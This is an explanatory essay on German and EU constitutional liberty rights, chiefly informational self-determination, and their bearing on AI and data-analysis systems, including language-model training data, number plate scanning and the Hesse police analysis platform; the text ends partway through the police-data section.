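# Constitutional Liberty Rights as Constraints on AI System Design

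## What constitutional liberty rights are and whom they bind

Constitutional liberty rights are rights to be free from interference in some sphere of life, such as speech, religion, work or the home, set out in a text that outranks ordinary legislation. In Germany that text is the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, and in the European Union it is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009. German and European courts and legislatures have applied two liberty rights in particular to systems that analyse data, score people and influence minds. One is informational self-determination, a German constitutional right to decide in principle on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. The other is freedom of thought. Both began as defences against the state, but private companies build most of these systems, so applying the rights to developers requires further law.

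Article 1(3) of the Basic Law, in the English text on Legislationline, binds the legislature, the executive and the judiciary to the basic rights "as directly applicable law". An ordinary statutory right is weaker, because the parliament that grants it can take it back. North Rhine-Westphalia generally banned riding in its forests in 1969, opened forest roads and tracks to riders in 1975, and confined them to marked bridleways in 1980. A rider complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which reviews laws and official acts against the Basic Law. The court's *Decision of the First Senate 1 BvR 921/85* (1989) upheld the withdrawal of a permission that had lasted five years. Parliament cannot withdraw a constitutional right in this way. It may limit the right, but must be able to justify the limit in court.

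Constitutions also contain equality rights and social rights. The Charter (European Union, 2016) has separate titles for Freedoms, Equality and Solidarity. A person who relies on an equality right complains of being treated worse than someone else. A person who relies on a social right wants the state to provide something, such as medical care. A person who relies on a liberty right complains that the state interfered when it should not have. A database that logged every resident's movements would seriously interfere with liberty, even though it would treat everyone alike and deprive nobody of a benefit.

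The scope of the liberty rights is disputed. Article 2(1) of the Basic Law guarantees the free development of one's personality, so long as one respects the rights of others, the constitutional order and the moral law. In *Elfes* (1957), the Federal Constitutional Court read this as a freedom to do anything at all. Judge Grimm dissented from that reading in the riding case. He argued that basic rights protect the integrity, autonomy and communication of the individual, and that counting riding through a wood or feeding pigeons among them trivialises the rest. The majority kept the wide reading because a narrower one would reduce citizens' freedom and because it doubted that courts could draw the line in practice. Goldhammer observes in *More Than Just Rights* that, as a result, the Court's attention moved from what a right covers to how to settle the many conflicts between rights.

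### The order of questions in a rights case

A court considers such a complaint in a fixed order. It asks what the right protects, whether the state has interfered with it, whether a valid statute permits the interference, and whether the interference is proportionate. The complainant must establish the first two points. The state must then justify the interference on the other two, and the measure is unlawful if the state fails on either.

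The opening questions were easy in the riding case because riding is a human activity and the state had restricted it. Interference is harder to identify where the state commands nothing. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 27 April 2021* (2021), which concerned the approval of a veterinary drug, treats indirect and factual effects as interferences if they are comparable to a command. Whether they are comparable depends on the purpose of the measure, the intensity of its effect and how directly the effect follows from the state's action. An authority's software often works indirectly, sorting and flagging people who may never receive an order.

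The statute must come from a legislature with the power to pass it, and it must be definite enough that officials do not have unreviewable discretion to forbid things. The riding law let the countryside authorities choose the bridleways. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this because planning a network of tracks means weighing the interests of riders, walkers and landowners place by place, which no statute could settle in advance.

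Proportionality has four steps. First, the legislature needs a legitimate aim. Here it was to keep walkers clear of horses, which make many people feel threatened and can endanger them on narrow tracks, and to spare them the broken ground. Second, the means must be suitable, meaning that it promotes the aim, and separate tracks do. Third, it must be necessary, meaning that no milder means would work equally well. The rider had named none and the Court could see none. The final step, proportionality in the narrower sense, weighs the burden of the measure against its benefit. The Court ruled against the rider because there were fewer riders than walkers, riding did more damage to the ground, the authorities had a duty to provide enough bridleways, and both groups could appeal to the same Article 2(1).

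Legal theorist Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* gives examples of other measures that failed. One law required falconers to pass a shooting test, which was unsuitable because it did nothing for the proper practice of falconry. Another banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate products. The ban was unnecessary, since a label would have protected shoppers just as well. Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case* recounts that an association against unfair competition had used the ban against a manufacturer.

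A third case was decided at the final step. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court in Düsseldorf made it pay 12,000 marks in damages. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" was one of a series of silly surnames that the magazine had given to several people, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most and could not justify damages. The court let the damages for "cripple" stand because that word humiliated him.

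Alexy notes that laws rarely fail the suitability test, because most measures achieve at least something, and that necessity matters far more in practice. Necessity also brings a technical system's design into question, because the state may not use a more intrusive version if a less intrusive one would serve the purpose as well. The narrower test depends on the severity of interference, meaning how much a measure restricts the right. In Alexy's formulation, the greater the detriment to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Courts often grade both sides as light, moderate or serious, and Alexy later assigned numbers to these grades. Petersen (2019), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, finds the theory only partly accurate as an account of the Court's case law.

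### Absolute rights and the protected essence

Most liberty rights are qualified, which means the state may limit them if it can answer all of these questions satisfactorily. If a right is absolute, any measure that interferes with what it protects is unlawful, however good the reason for it. The leading example is human dignity under Article 1(1) of the Basic Law. In the riding decision, the court also mentioned a core of private life that public authority may not enter at all, but riding plainly lay outside it.

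An absolute right works as a flat prohibition, which a measure either respects or breaks. The demands of a qualified right depend on the measure's purpose, the alternatives and the weight of competing interests. Absolute rights are therefore easier to state as instructions for engineers, though it can be hard to decide what falls within them.

Even qualified rights have a core that cannot be limited for any reason. Article 19(2) of the Basic Law forbids any encroachment on the essence (*Wesensgehalt*) of a basic right. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, reproduced in *Article 52* by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), a limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the right's essence, be necessary, and serve either an objective of general interest that the Union recognises or the rights of others.

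Neither text defines the essence of a right, and protecting the essence alone would be a poor substitute for proportionality. Alexy argues this against Ralf Poscher, a critic who had named a guaranteed minimum as one alternative to Alexy's reading of rights. If only the minimum counted, the state could seriously restrict a right for a trivial reason as long as some remnant survived, and Alexy thinks nobody could defend a judgment that allowed this. The Charter avoids the problem by requiring restrictions to be proportionate as well as to respect the essence.

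### Three layers of rights

The Basic Law, the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights all protect people in Germany. The Convention is a treaty that binds every EU member state and many other countries.

| Catalogue | When it applies in Germany | Who has the last word on its meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic Law | To all German public authority, except where EU law fully determines the matter | Federal Constitutional Court |
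| Charter | Where Germany implements EU law; alone where EU law fully determines the matter | Court of Justice of the European Union |
| Convention | In all cases, mainly as a guide to reading the other two | European Court of Human Rights |

The Convention does not have constitutional rank in Germany, but German judges must take it into account when they interpret the Basic Law. Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, though the Charter may protect more. These rules limit how far the catalogues diverge.

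The boundary between the Basic Law and the Charter took longer to settle. The Federal Constitutional Court drew it on 6 November 2019, in two orders on the right to be forgotten.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten I* (2019) concerned a man who shot two people dead on a yacht in 1981 and was sentenced to life in prison the following year. The magazine *Der Spiegel* named him in three articles, which it put in its free online archive in 1999. He left prison in 2002, and by 2009 a search for his name returned the articles near the top of the results. He sued the publisher and lost before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Because EU data protection law leaves it to each member state to reconcile privacy with press freedom, the Constitutional Court applied the Basic Law. In such cases, it presumes that the Basic Law also secures the level of protection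 the Charter requires, unless there are specific indications to the contrary.

*Right to be forgotten II* reached the opposite result. The head of a company had given an interview to the broadcaster NDR for a programme, aired in January 2010, that accused her of treating a dismissed employee unfairly. She sued Google for listing the transcript among the top results for her name. EU law uniformly regulates what personal data a search engine may show. The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) held that the Charter alone applies in such cases, because a uniform law needs a uniform standard of rights. The Court also decided, for the first time, to apply the Charter itself. It reasoned that an individual cannot bring a constitutional complaint to the Court of Justice, so nobody would otherwise check whether German courts had respected the Charter in a particular case. The Court of Justice keeps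 the final say on what the Charter means, and unresolved questions of interpretation must go there.

Which catalogue applies depends on the particular provision. A regulation normally settles a matter for the whole Union, but it can contain clauses that leave member states some latitude. The Federal Constitutional Court asks whether a provision "seeks to accommodate diversity and different value decisions". One company's system could therefore fall under the Charter for one function and under the Basic Law for another. In practice the difference may be small. The court examined both catalogues in its 2021 drug case and observed that they generally lead to the same outcome. Where the Charter takes precedence, the Basic Law would still apply if European protection fell below what Germany regards as indispensable.

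### How the rights reach private developers

A police force or ministry that buys an AI system must respect basic rights when using it. It cannot lawfully use the system in a way that breaches those rights, so the vendor must supply a product that it can lawfully use or lose the customer. A company that runs its own system on its own customers is not bound in the same way, because the Basic Law imposes no general duty on private parties to respect each other's basic rights.

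German law got around this limit in a dispute over a film. In 1950 Erich Lüth, head of the Hamburg state press office, called on cinemas and the public to boycott a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The production company and the distributor obtained a court order against him under section 826 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable for harm they inflict contrary to *gute Sitten*, or "proper conduct". Lüth invoked his right to free expression in response, although everyone in the dispute was acting as a private party.

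In *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958), the Federal Constitutional Court started from the classic view that basic rights protect the citizen against the state, and added that they also form an objective system of values for the whole legal order. *Lüth and Elfes* explains that the court rejected both the view that basic rights stop at the border of private law and the view that they bind citizens directly towards one another. Basic rights bind civil judges because judges are organs of the state, so judges must interpret open phrases in private law, such as "proper conduct", in the light of those rights. A judge who ignores a basic right violates it by the judgment itself, and the losing party can challenge that judgment in the Constitutional Court, as Lüth did successfully.

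Lawyers call this influence indirect third-party effect (*mittelbare Drittwirkung*). It operates only when a court applies a rule of private law to a dispute. The Constitutional Court then checks only whether the civil court recognized how basic rights bear on the case, not whether it applied the rest of the law correctly. Each ruling strikes a balance for one set of facts, usually after the harm has occurred, so the doctrine offers guidance to an engineer deciding what to build, but seldom a definite rule.

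For data processing, the most important text is again *Right to be forgotten I*. The Federal Constitutional Court had developed informational self-determination against the state, starting with its census judgment of 1983. In 2019 it extended this protection to data processing by private companies, because these companies, often with a strong market position, now provide basic services on the basis of extensive data collection, and people can hardly refuse if they want to take part in ordinary life. The Court was concerned that others could take a person's data and use it in opaque ways to assign traits, types or profiles to them. The person has no control over these, though they affect how freely the person can develop and take part in society. Much commercial scoring software fits this description.

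The right nevertheless works differently against a company. When the state processes data, each step of collection and use counts as a separate interference and needs a statute that ties it to a specific purpose. Between private parties, there is no such presumption against the party processing the data. The company has its own freedom to gather and use information, even to change the purpose, and a court balances that freedom against the person's right. The outcome depends on factors such as how unavoidable the situation was, how unequal the parties are, how important the service is to society and how much power the company has. If a company is so dominant that its position resembles the state's, or if it provides the framework for public communication, its obligations can approach or even equal those of the state. The Court added that the constitution may then require strict rules on how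 the company structures its processing and limits it to a purpose.

The passages on companies and profiles are less firm than they sound, because the Court did not need them to reach its result and did not apply them to any company. It held that informational self-determination was not at issue, because the man objected to newspaper articles that he could read for himself and not to any hidden use of his data. It decided the case on a related right, which protects people against statements about them. Still, the Court meant the passages as a considered statement of how it intends to proceed.

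The Court gave the man no right to have the articles deleted, but it told the civil courts to consider what technical means the publisher had to protect him, especially against searches for his name. Such means can make an article harder to find while leaving it complete in the archive. The balance between the two constitutional rights therefore depended partly on a technical feature of the publisher's website.

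Constitutional rights can also affect private parties through legislation. Under Article 1(1) of the Basic Law the state must protect human dignity as well as respect it, and German constitutional law recognises duties to protect other basic rights too, including against dangers from private parties. The state can therefore violate a right by doing nothing. The abstract of *The Constitution as an objective order of values* lists such positive duties, together with third-party effect, among the consequences of the theory behind the Lüth judgment. The article calls that theory unnecessary and undesirable because the same consequences can rest on other foundations. The duty's practical weakness is that it leaves the choice of means largely to parliament. Thousands of worried citizens went to the Court in what Goldhammer calls the "risk cases", on nuclear power, radiation and genetic engineering,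 but it never demanded the greatest possible safety.

European law has no doctrine of indirect third-party effect under that name. Article 51 of the Charter, as worded in FRA's *General provisions*, addresses EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law. It does not mention companies. The Court of Justice has let people rely directly on a few Charter provisions against private parties, including the ban on discrimination and the right to paid leave. More often, it interprets EU legislation in light of the Charter, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court regards the effect as similar to that of the German doctrine. The main Charter rights concerning data are Article 7, on private life, and Article 8, on personal data.

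Constitutional liberty rights therefore reach companies mainly through legislation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, binds companies directly, without a civil judge first having to interpret "proper conduct". It also requires them to build data protection into the design of their systems. Even the woman who sued Google in the name of her basic rights had to base her claim on provisions of the Data Protection Act and the Civil Code. Day to day, a developer has to comply with a statute. The constitutional right guides the judges who interpret that statute and limits what parliament may put in it.

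### Companies have liberty rights too

One objection is that these rights also protect the developer. A citizen is free by default, and the state must justify restricting that freedom. But when both parties are private, both are free by default, so a rule that protects one restricts the other.

The objection is valid but limited. Article 12(1) of the Basic Law guarantees the freedom to practise an occupation, and Article 19(3) extends it to companies. This freedom covers decisions about what kind and quality of product to sell, as well as trade secrets, including technical know-how in the broadest sense. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that the state touches the protected sphere when it demands that a business disclose such know-how. A law that made a developer reveal how its system assesses people would therefore have to be justified under Article 12(1). The Charter's counterpart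 is the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16, which companies from outside the Union can also rely on, as Google did.

These freedoms are qualified, however, and commercial interests have carried little weight against personality rights. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *Right to be forgotten II* that a search engine operator's economic interests alone are in principle not enough to justify restricting the protection of the person concerned. Google also could not rely on freedom of expression to defend its list of results. The Court accepted that the ranking is not neutral and can influence what users think, but a search engine does not aim to spread any particular opinion, and Google had not claimed that it did.

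The woman still lost, because a ban on the link would have restricted the broadcaster's freedom of expression and because the public had an interest in a report about her professional conduct. Google could invoke those interests even though they belonged to others. A company that scores people for its own commercial purposes will often have no third party's freedom of expression to invoke, and must then rely on its business interest and whatever the scoring does for its customers.

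## Informational self-determination

In 1983 West Germany planned a census of its whole population. The Census Act required residents to state, among other things, their religious membership, main source of income, occupation and means of travel to work. Those who refused could be fined. Municipalities could also use the answers to correct their population registers, and the statistical offices could pass individual records, without names, to ministries and local authorities. Many people filed constitutional complaints, and the census did not go ahead that year. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), usually called the census judgment, established the right to informational self-determination.

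The right gives individuals the authority, in principle, to "decide themselves on the disclosure and use of their personal data". Personal data means information about the circumstances of an identified or identifiable person. The term "informational self-determination" predates the Court's judgment. BvD (2023), a German association of data protection officers, traces it to a 1971 expert report by Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues. Data protection law also existed before the judgment, as Hesse had passed a statute in 1970. Garnett writes in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality* that the judgment gave such legislation a constitutional foundation.

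### How the Court derived the right

The complainants had invoked several rights that the Basic Law names expressly, but none of them barred the census questions. The inviolability of the home protects against officials entering or bugging a home, and a written question about the rent does neither. Freedom of expression protects opinions, but the census collected facts. Freedom of faith includes the freedom not to disclose one's beliefs, but the constitution lets the state ask about religious membership in a statutory survey.

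The remaining basis was the general right of personality, which German courts derive from Article 2(1) and Article 1(1) together. Article 2(1) alone protects even horse riding in a forest. Combined with the guarantee of human dignity, it protects a person's ability to shape their own life, and the Court holds that this protection can extend to new dangers. Earlier decisions had implied that individuals may in principle decide how much of their personal life to disclose, and in 1983 the Court applied this idea to computerized data processing.

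The Court reasoned that automatic processing had made it possible to keep details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with data from elsewhere into a nearly complete profile. The person has little control over whether the profile is accurate or how others use it. In the Court's view, people determine their own lives only if they can decide what to do and act on the decision. Those who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to plan, and those who fear a permanent record of unusual behaviour will try not to stand out. They may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' initiative if they expect the authorities to note who attends. This also harms society, because a democracy depends on citizens who take part. The Court concluded that the free development of personality now requires protection against the unlimited collection, storage,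 use and sharing of personal data.

This argument rests on a prediction about behaviour, which is easier to accept when the data concern a demonstration than when they concern the journey to work. A further argument applies to routine questions too. What an item of data reveals depends on its content, its use and the other data available. The length of a commute reveals little alone, but combined with the home address and working hours, which the census also recorded, it shows when a flat is likely to be empty. The Court held that, with automatic processing, no data can be considered insignificant any longer.

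The words "in principle" in the definition make this a qualified right, which the state may restrict for an overriding public interest. When it does, the legislature must provide organisational and procedural safeguards, such as duties to inform people and delete data, and supervision by independent data protection officers.

### Purpose limitation

The Court tied the use of data to the purpose of its collection because the danger lies largely in later use. Under this principle of purpose limitation, the legislature must specify precisely what the data is for. Officials may collect only what that purpose requires, and they need a further legal basis to use the data for anything else. The state may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes it has yet to define. Helbing, in *German Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), judgment of 15 December 1983*, finds the same idea in Article 5(1)(b)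 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Statistics are an exception, since nobody can predict every question that a census will help to answer. The Court accepted the open-ended purpose but required other safeguards. Statistical offices had to anonymise the data as soon as possible, keep names and identification numbers separate until they could delete them, and treat everything as confidential in the meantime. The law also had to keep census officials from working close to their own homes, where they might read their neighbours' forms.

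On this basis the Court upheld the questionnaire, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down the transfers to registers, ministries and municipalities. Parliament had forbidden the use of the register comparison against the individuals concerned, but the Court thought this too weak. Registration offices passed data on to other authorities, so citizens could not foresee where their answers would end up. Data without names or addresses could still be transferred to scientists. Whether a transfer of the same answers was lawful therefore depended on the data flow. *The birth of informational self-determination* (poklaszlo, 2023) reports that Germany finally held the census in 1987, with the safeguards in place.

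### Secrecy, ownership and the Charter rights

Informational self-determination covers even facts that anyone can observe, whereas a right to secrecy would protect information only while it stayed hidden. In an order on number plates, the Federal Constitutional Court (2018) held that people in public keep their interest in not having an automatic system record information about them and store it for further use.

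The right is not ownership either. An owner can normally exclude everyone else, but the census judgment denies individuals unlimited control over "their" data. Information about a person also depicts social reality and cannot belong to that person alone. A record of a quarrel between neighbours, for instance, is about both of them. Confusion over ownership is not limited to Germany. Pearce (2018), in *Personality, property and other provocations*, examines whether the data protection right in the EU Charter confers proprietary or personal interests, and calls the subject a conceptual muddle.

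The Charter divides this protection between two articles. Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data, whether or not it is private, and lists conditions for processing it: fairness, specified purposes, consent or another legal basis, access, correction and independent supervision. Article 8 thus states much of what German judges had to derive. The German right starts from the individual's power to decide, while Article 8 starts from the rules a processor must follow, but the results are often similar. Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, quotes a 2020 ruling in which the Court of Justice found that storing people's traffic and location data interferes with both articles, even if the data is not sensitive and nobody suffers any inconvenience.

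### The gap that the 2008 right fills

Informational self-determination concerns the collection and use of data, and does not fully cover a break-in to the computer where a person keeps most of their personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008) dealt with a law that let North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence agency secretly break into computers. The judges used the same two articles to derive a further right, which protects the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems.

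They first looked for gaps in the existing protection. The secrecy of telecommunications covers messages in transit, but not files on a disk or messages that the recipient has stored. The inviolability of the home protects a place, but an intruder can enter a laptop over a network without knowing where it is. Informational self-determination applies to particular acts of data collection. Because a computer stores data that its user entered deliberately and much more that it generates itself, a single intrusion can yield a picture of the whole person without further collection.

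The 2008 right therefore protects the system as a whole. Its confidentiality element covers the data held in the system. Its integrity element applies as soon as an outsider can use the system's functions or storage, even before reading a file, because the main technical barrier to spying and manipulation is then gone. The right covers personal computers, versatile mobile phones and similar devices that can reveal significant parts of someone's life. Informational self-determination is enough to cover a simple control unit in a household appliance if the unit is not connected to a network.

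The state may secretly infiltrate such a system only if facts indicate a concrete danger to life, limb, liberty or public interests on which the state's existence or the basis of human existence depends. If investigators want only to intercept current calls or messages on the device, only the secrecy of telecommunications applies, provided that technical precautions and legal rules confine the software to that traffic. An interception tool that can also read stored files must meet the stricter standard for infiltration.

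### A number plate deleted at once

The Bavarian police used concealed devices to read the number plates of passing cars, together with the place, time and direction of travel. The system compared each plate with police search lists and deleted it immediately if there was no match. A driver asked the courts to stop this. The Federal Administrative Court found no interference with the driver's rights because the police had no interest in people who were not on the lists. A 2008 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court supported this view, having found no interference where a system promptly compares plates and deletes them without further evaluation.

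In 2018 the Constitutional Court reversed its position and decided that checking a license plate restricts freedom, whatever the result. It kept an exception for data that a system picks up only for technical reasons and deletes immediately and anonymously, without any official interest in it. The scanned plates did not qualify because the police had to check every car to find the few wanted ones, so they had a specific interest in each. Drivers could continue their journey undisturbed only if the lists contained nothing against them. The Court held that a free society lets people move about without having to prove their innocence in this way.

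The judges distinguished the scanner from speed cameras, which measure driving without recording who is at the wheel and photograph a car only after detecting a violation. A speed camera therefore interferes only with the rights of the drivers it photographs. The scanner might add equally few pictures to the files, but it identifies cars before selecting which ones to keep on record. Deleting data quickly makes the interference less severe but does not remove it.

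Whether the police could justify the scanning was a separate question. It was easier to justify because a plate is less personal than a face and drivers without a match suffered no consequences, but the large number of people checked, the secrecy and the kind of lists involved counted against it. The Court found the Bavarian rules largely but not entirely constitutional. It has not yet ruled on facial recognition. *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector* uses the order as a guide and argues that its limits must apply all the more to faces.

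### A sensitive fact inferred from harmless data

Suppose an authority lawfully records which cars use a public car park, and an analyst notices that one is parked beside a dialysis clinic three times a week. The driver has told nobody about an illness. Each entry is harmless on its own, and the sensitive fact appears only when someone links them.

The definition covers the case, though its first half, on disclosure, fits badly. The driver never decided to disclose the illness, so asking whether they consented to its disclosure makes little sense. But they do have a say in how their data is used, and the authority has put parking records to a new use. The Federal Constitutional Court had this danger in mind in 1983 when it refused to treat any data as insignificant. In the number plate order, it said expressly that linking data can produce new information and conclusions that harm a person's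 interest in confidentiality. Checking for free parking spaces and detecting illness are also different purposes, so the analysis would need its own legal basis. The Court considered such analysis again in its 2023 judgment on police data.

An inference may also be wrong, as it would be if the driver worked at the clinic. A right that protected only true secrets would not help here, but in the census judgment the court also objected to profiles whose accuracy the person cannot control. The definition protects people less when the revealing pattern comes from other people's data. If a company learns from a million customers that a certain shopping habit often accompanies depression, a new customer has no say over that general finding, and their right begins only when the company applies it to them.

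### A language model trained on personal data

A large language model generates text by predicting which fragment should come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The training text usually includes personal data, and copying and processing that data is a use of it. Whether the finished weights contain personal data is disputed. If they do, storing the model or passing it on is a further use, and a person's right to have data erased may extend to the model itself. If they do not, such claims apply only to what users type in and what the model produces.

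The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) took the second view. In its example, software splits the name Mia Müller before training into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in other words. The model learns how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context, compared with "he", which would make *Mühe* ("effort"). In the authority's view, these relationships describe language, not a person. The Court of Justice had classed IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these points to somebody.

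One objection is that models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection answered that a match between a model's output and its training text might be a coincidence, and that extracting personal details typically required a targeted attack. Under the case law, information counts as personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority doubted that such attacks met this standard. It accepted that training must comply with data protection law, but concluded that unlawful training would not make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

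The argument from fragments is weak because single letters do not refer to anybody either, yet a text written with them can. The argument fails if the model retains enough of the fragments' order to reproduce a fact about someone. The argument from effort is better, but it depends on how effective current attacks are. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025) lists successful extractions from models between GPT-2 in 2021 and GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude in 2025, including personal contact details. Pesch also notes that findings about one model often do not carry over to another.

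Others argue that whether a model contains personal data depends on what it has memorised. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, argues that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorised, usually because they occurred often in the training text, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) goes further, arguing that a model that memorises even a small amount of personal data typically falls under data protection law.

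The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, declined in its Opinion 28/2024 to adopt a general rule on whether AI models are anonymous. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, quotes its view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so the authorities must examine each model. According to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in its training data or extract their data through queries. The Board agreed with Hamburg that unlawful training does not automatically make later use unlawful, but *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* reports that the Board expects companies to check how a model was developed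 before they use it.

German courts have mostly dealt with the training stage. In May 2025 a consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused on 23 May. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the court found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that no milder means would work as well, and that Meta could not reliably anonymise such large amounts of data. Users had received notice and could object, so Meta did not need their consent. This was a provisional assessment in urgent proceedings. Pesch criticises the court for relying heavily on a one-page press release that the Irish data protection authority issued the night before the hearing. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected another application against Meta for lack of urgency,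 without deciding whether the training was lawful.

According to two people who attended the Cologne hearing and spoke to Pesch, the Hamburg commissioner abandoned the Hamburg thesis during the hearing. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) opened a consultation on the premise that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

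Copyright rulings in 2026 have strengthened the case against the thesis. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes a Munich Regional Court judgment against the music generator Suno. The court held that a model from which one can retrieve a song contains a copy of it, and compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original. An English court had taken the opposite view in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. At EU level, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as involving reproduction, though Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible in that case. The copyright test is whether a copy exists, which differs from the data protection test of whether information relates to an identifiable person, but the Munich court's finding still rejects the premise that weights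 can hold only abstract patterns.

By late 2026, the Board's position was therefore the closest to common ground. It holds that some models contain personal data, and that finding out whether a particular model does requires testing it. The rules on training may still become looser. In *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training*, Dachwitz (2026) reports that the privacy organisation noyb and its founder Max Schrems warn that companies could soon find it even easier to train AI on Europeans' data.

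Under the reasoning of the census judgment, the state could not normally use identifiable data to train a general-purpose model, because such a model has no specified purpose when its training begins. The Court allowed open-ended purposes in statistics, but only on condition of early anonymisation and the removal of identifiers. A developer might argue that training resembles statistics, and the Danish data protection authority has compared a model to a statistical report. But a model that can be prompted into giving someone's telephone number does not meet the Court's condition.

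### Poscher's case against an independent right

Poscher thinks such difficulties show that the right itself is misconceived. He argues that courts no longer speak of data as property but still treat every collection, storage and combination of data as a separate interference, just as every unauthorised use of a car infringes its owner's rights. On this view, a processor produces millions of interferences in fractions of a second. Self-learning systems change their own decision criteria in response to data, so even their programmers cannot say which data the system used or how it weighted them, and nobody can examine the interferences one by one.

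Poscher therefore denies that data protection is a separate fundamental right. He argues that all the other fundamental rights provide it by extending their protection to an earlier stage. Normally, a person cannot sue because police habits make it more likely that officers will one day break up a meeting, but where personal data is concerned, rights already protect against such abstract dangers. A register of political beliefs endangers equality because someone might use it to discriminate, and a disclosed address can endanger life, as when a stalker obtained a woman's address from a public authority and killed her. Poscher points out that the census judgment used freedom of assembly as an example, and that the Court of Justice always cites Article 8 of the Charter together with another right. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a court can illustrate an independent right with the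 other freedoms it serves.

One advantage of this view is that it sets a threshold below which risks need no justification. Courts do not order a city to cut down healthy trees because a storm might topple them, and Poscher would likewise accept some everyday digital risks. His university's alumni network once refused to give him the addresses of his own faculty's graduates because they had not consented, and his doctor asked him to sign a form so that the assistants could call him by name from the waiting room. However, these examples partly reflect excessive caution by administrators. The GDPR does not always require consent, and the Cologne court let Meta train its models without it.

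Poscher would also judge a system by its behaviour in use. If the police rely on facial recognition, the relevant risk is that they arrest the wrong person, and the law can reduce that risk by requiring further evidence before an arrest. Lawyers can assess the risk without knowing how the software processed each item of data.

Defenders of an independent right can accept much of this. The Court itself held in 2008 that informational self-determination protects people as soon as their personality is in danger. But these defenders reject Poscher's claim that collecting and processing data does no harm in itself. The number plate order, although not a reply to him, treats the check itself as a loss of freedom, even for drivers who face no consequences. Poscher could answer that the freedom to travel unobserved is one of the substantive liberties he wants to protect, in which case both approaches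 would reach the same result.

The two approaches differ more when nobody knows what collected data will be used for. If informational self-determination is an independent right, the state must justify the collection before it starts. Under Poscher's approach, someone must first show that the danger exceeds an everyday risk, which is hard for citizens who cannot tell what others know about them. His approach would therefore need to put that burden on the operator. He does call for a risk analysis of each system, but an operator who concluded that the risk was trivial would not have to justify the system further.

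His objection to counting interferences is also less damaging than it looks, because a court can examine a system as a whole without giving up the independent right. In the number plate order, the Federal Constitutional Court recognised separate interferences but assessed the severity of the whole measure uniformly, regardless of the result for any one driver. The drawback of keeping that right is that even harmless processing by the state needs a legal basis, as Poscher's alumni office understood.

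## How system design changes the severity of an interference: the German police data judgment

The Bavarian number plate scanner had one function, so the Federal Constitutional Court could judge it as a whole, but a police analysis platform can look up one suspect's address or search millions of records for suspicious patterns, depending on its settings and data. The leading decision on such platforms is the Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment of 16 February on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. The Court held that the police may analyse their data automatically, but that the grounds they need depend on how intrusive an analysis the law allows. It also listed the features that make an analysis more or less intrusive.

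### The platform in Hesse

Hesse bought the Gotham software from the US company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later its parliament passed § 25a of the state's police act, which gave the existing practice a specific legal basis. Hamburg adopted almost the same wording in 2019, as § 49 of its act on police data, but its police had not yet used the power when the Court ruled. Both provisions allowed the police to analyse data to avert a danger to certain legal interests. They also allowed analysis as a precaution, before anyone had identified a danger, to prevent serious offences listed in the Code of Criminal Procedure.

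hessenDATA drew automatically on three databases. POLAS held law enforcement data, CRIME-ST held data kept for future investigations, and ComVor was the system in which officers managed all their cases. The platform synchronised with these sources at regular intervals, which helped the police to comply with deletion deadlines. They also analysed the contents of seized phones, internal police messages, and traffic data, which records who communicated with whom, when and where. Some of this came from radio cell queries, which list the phones that connected to a particular mast. Officers could request data from other German states, federal authorities and foreign countries, and they could add data from social networks if a court had ordered it. The platform had no direct connection to the internet and used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

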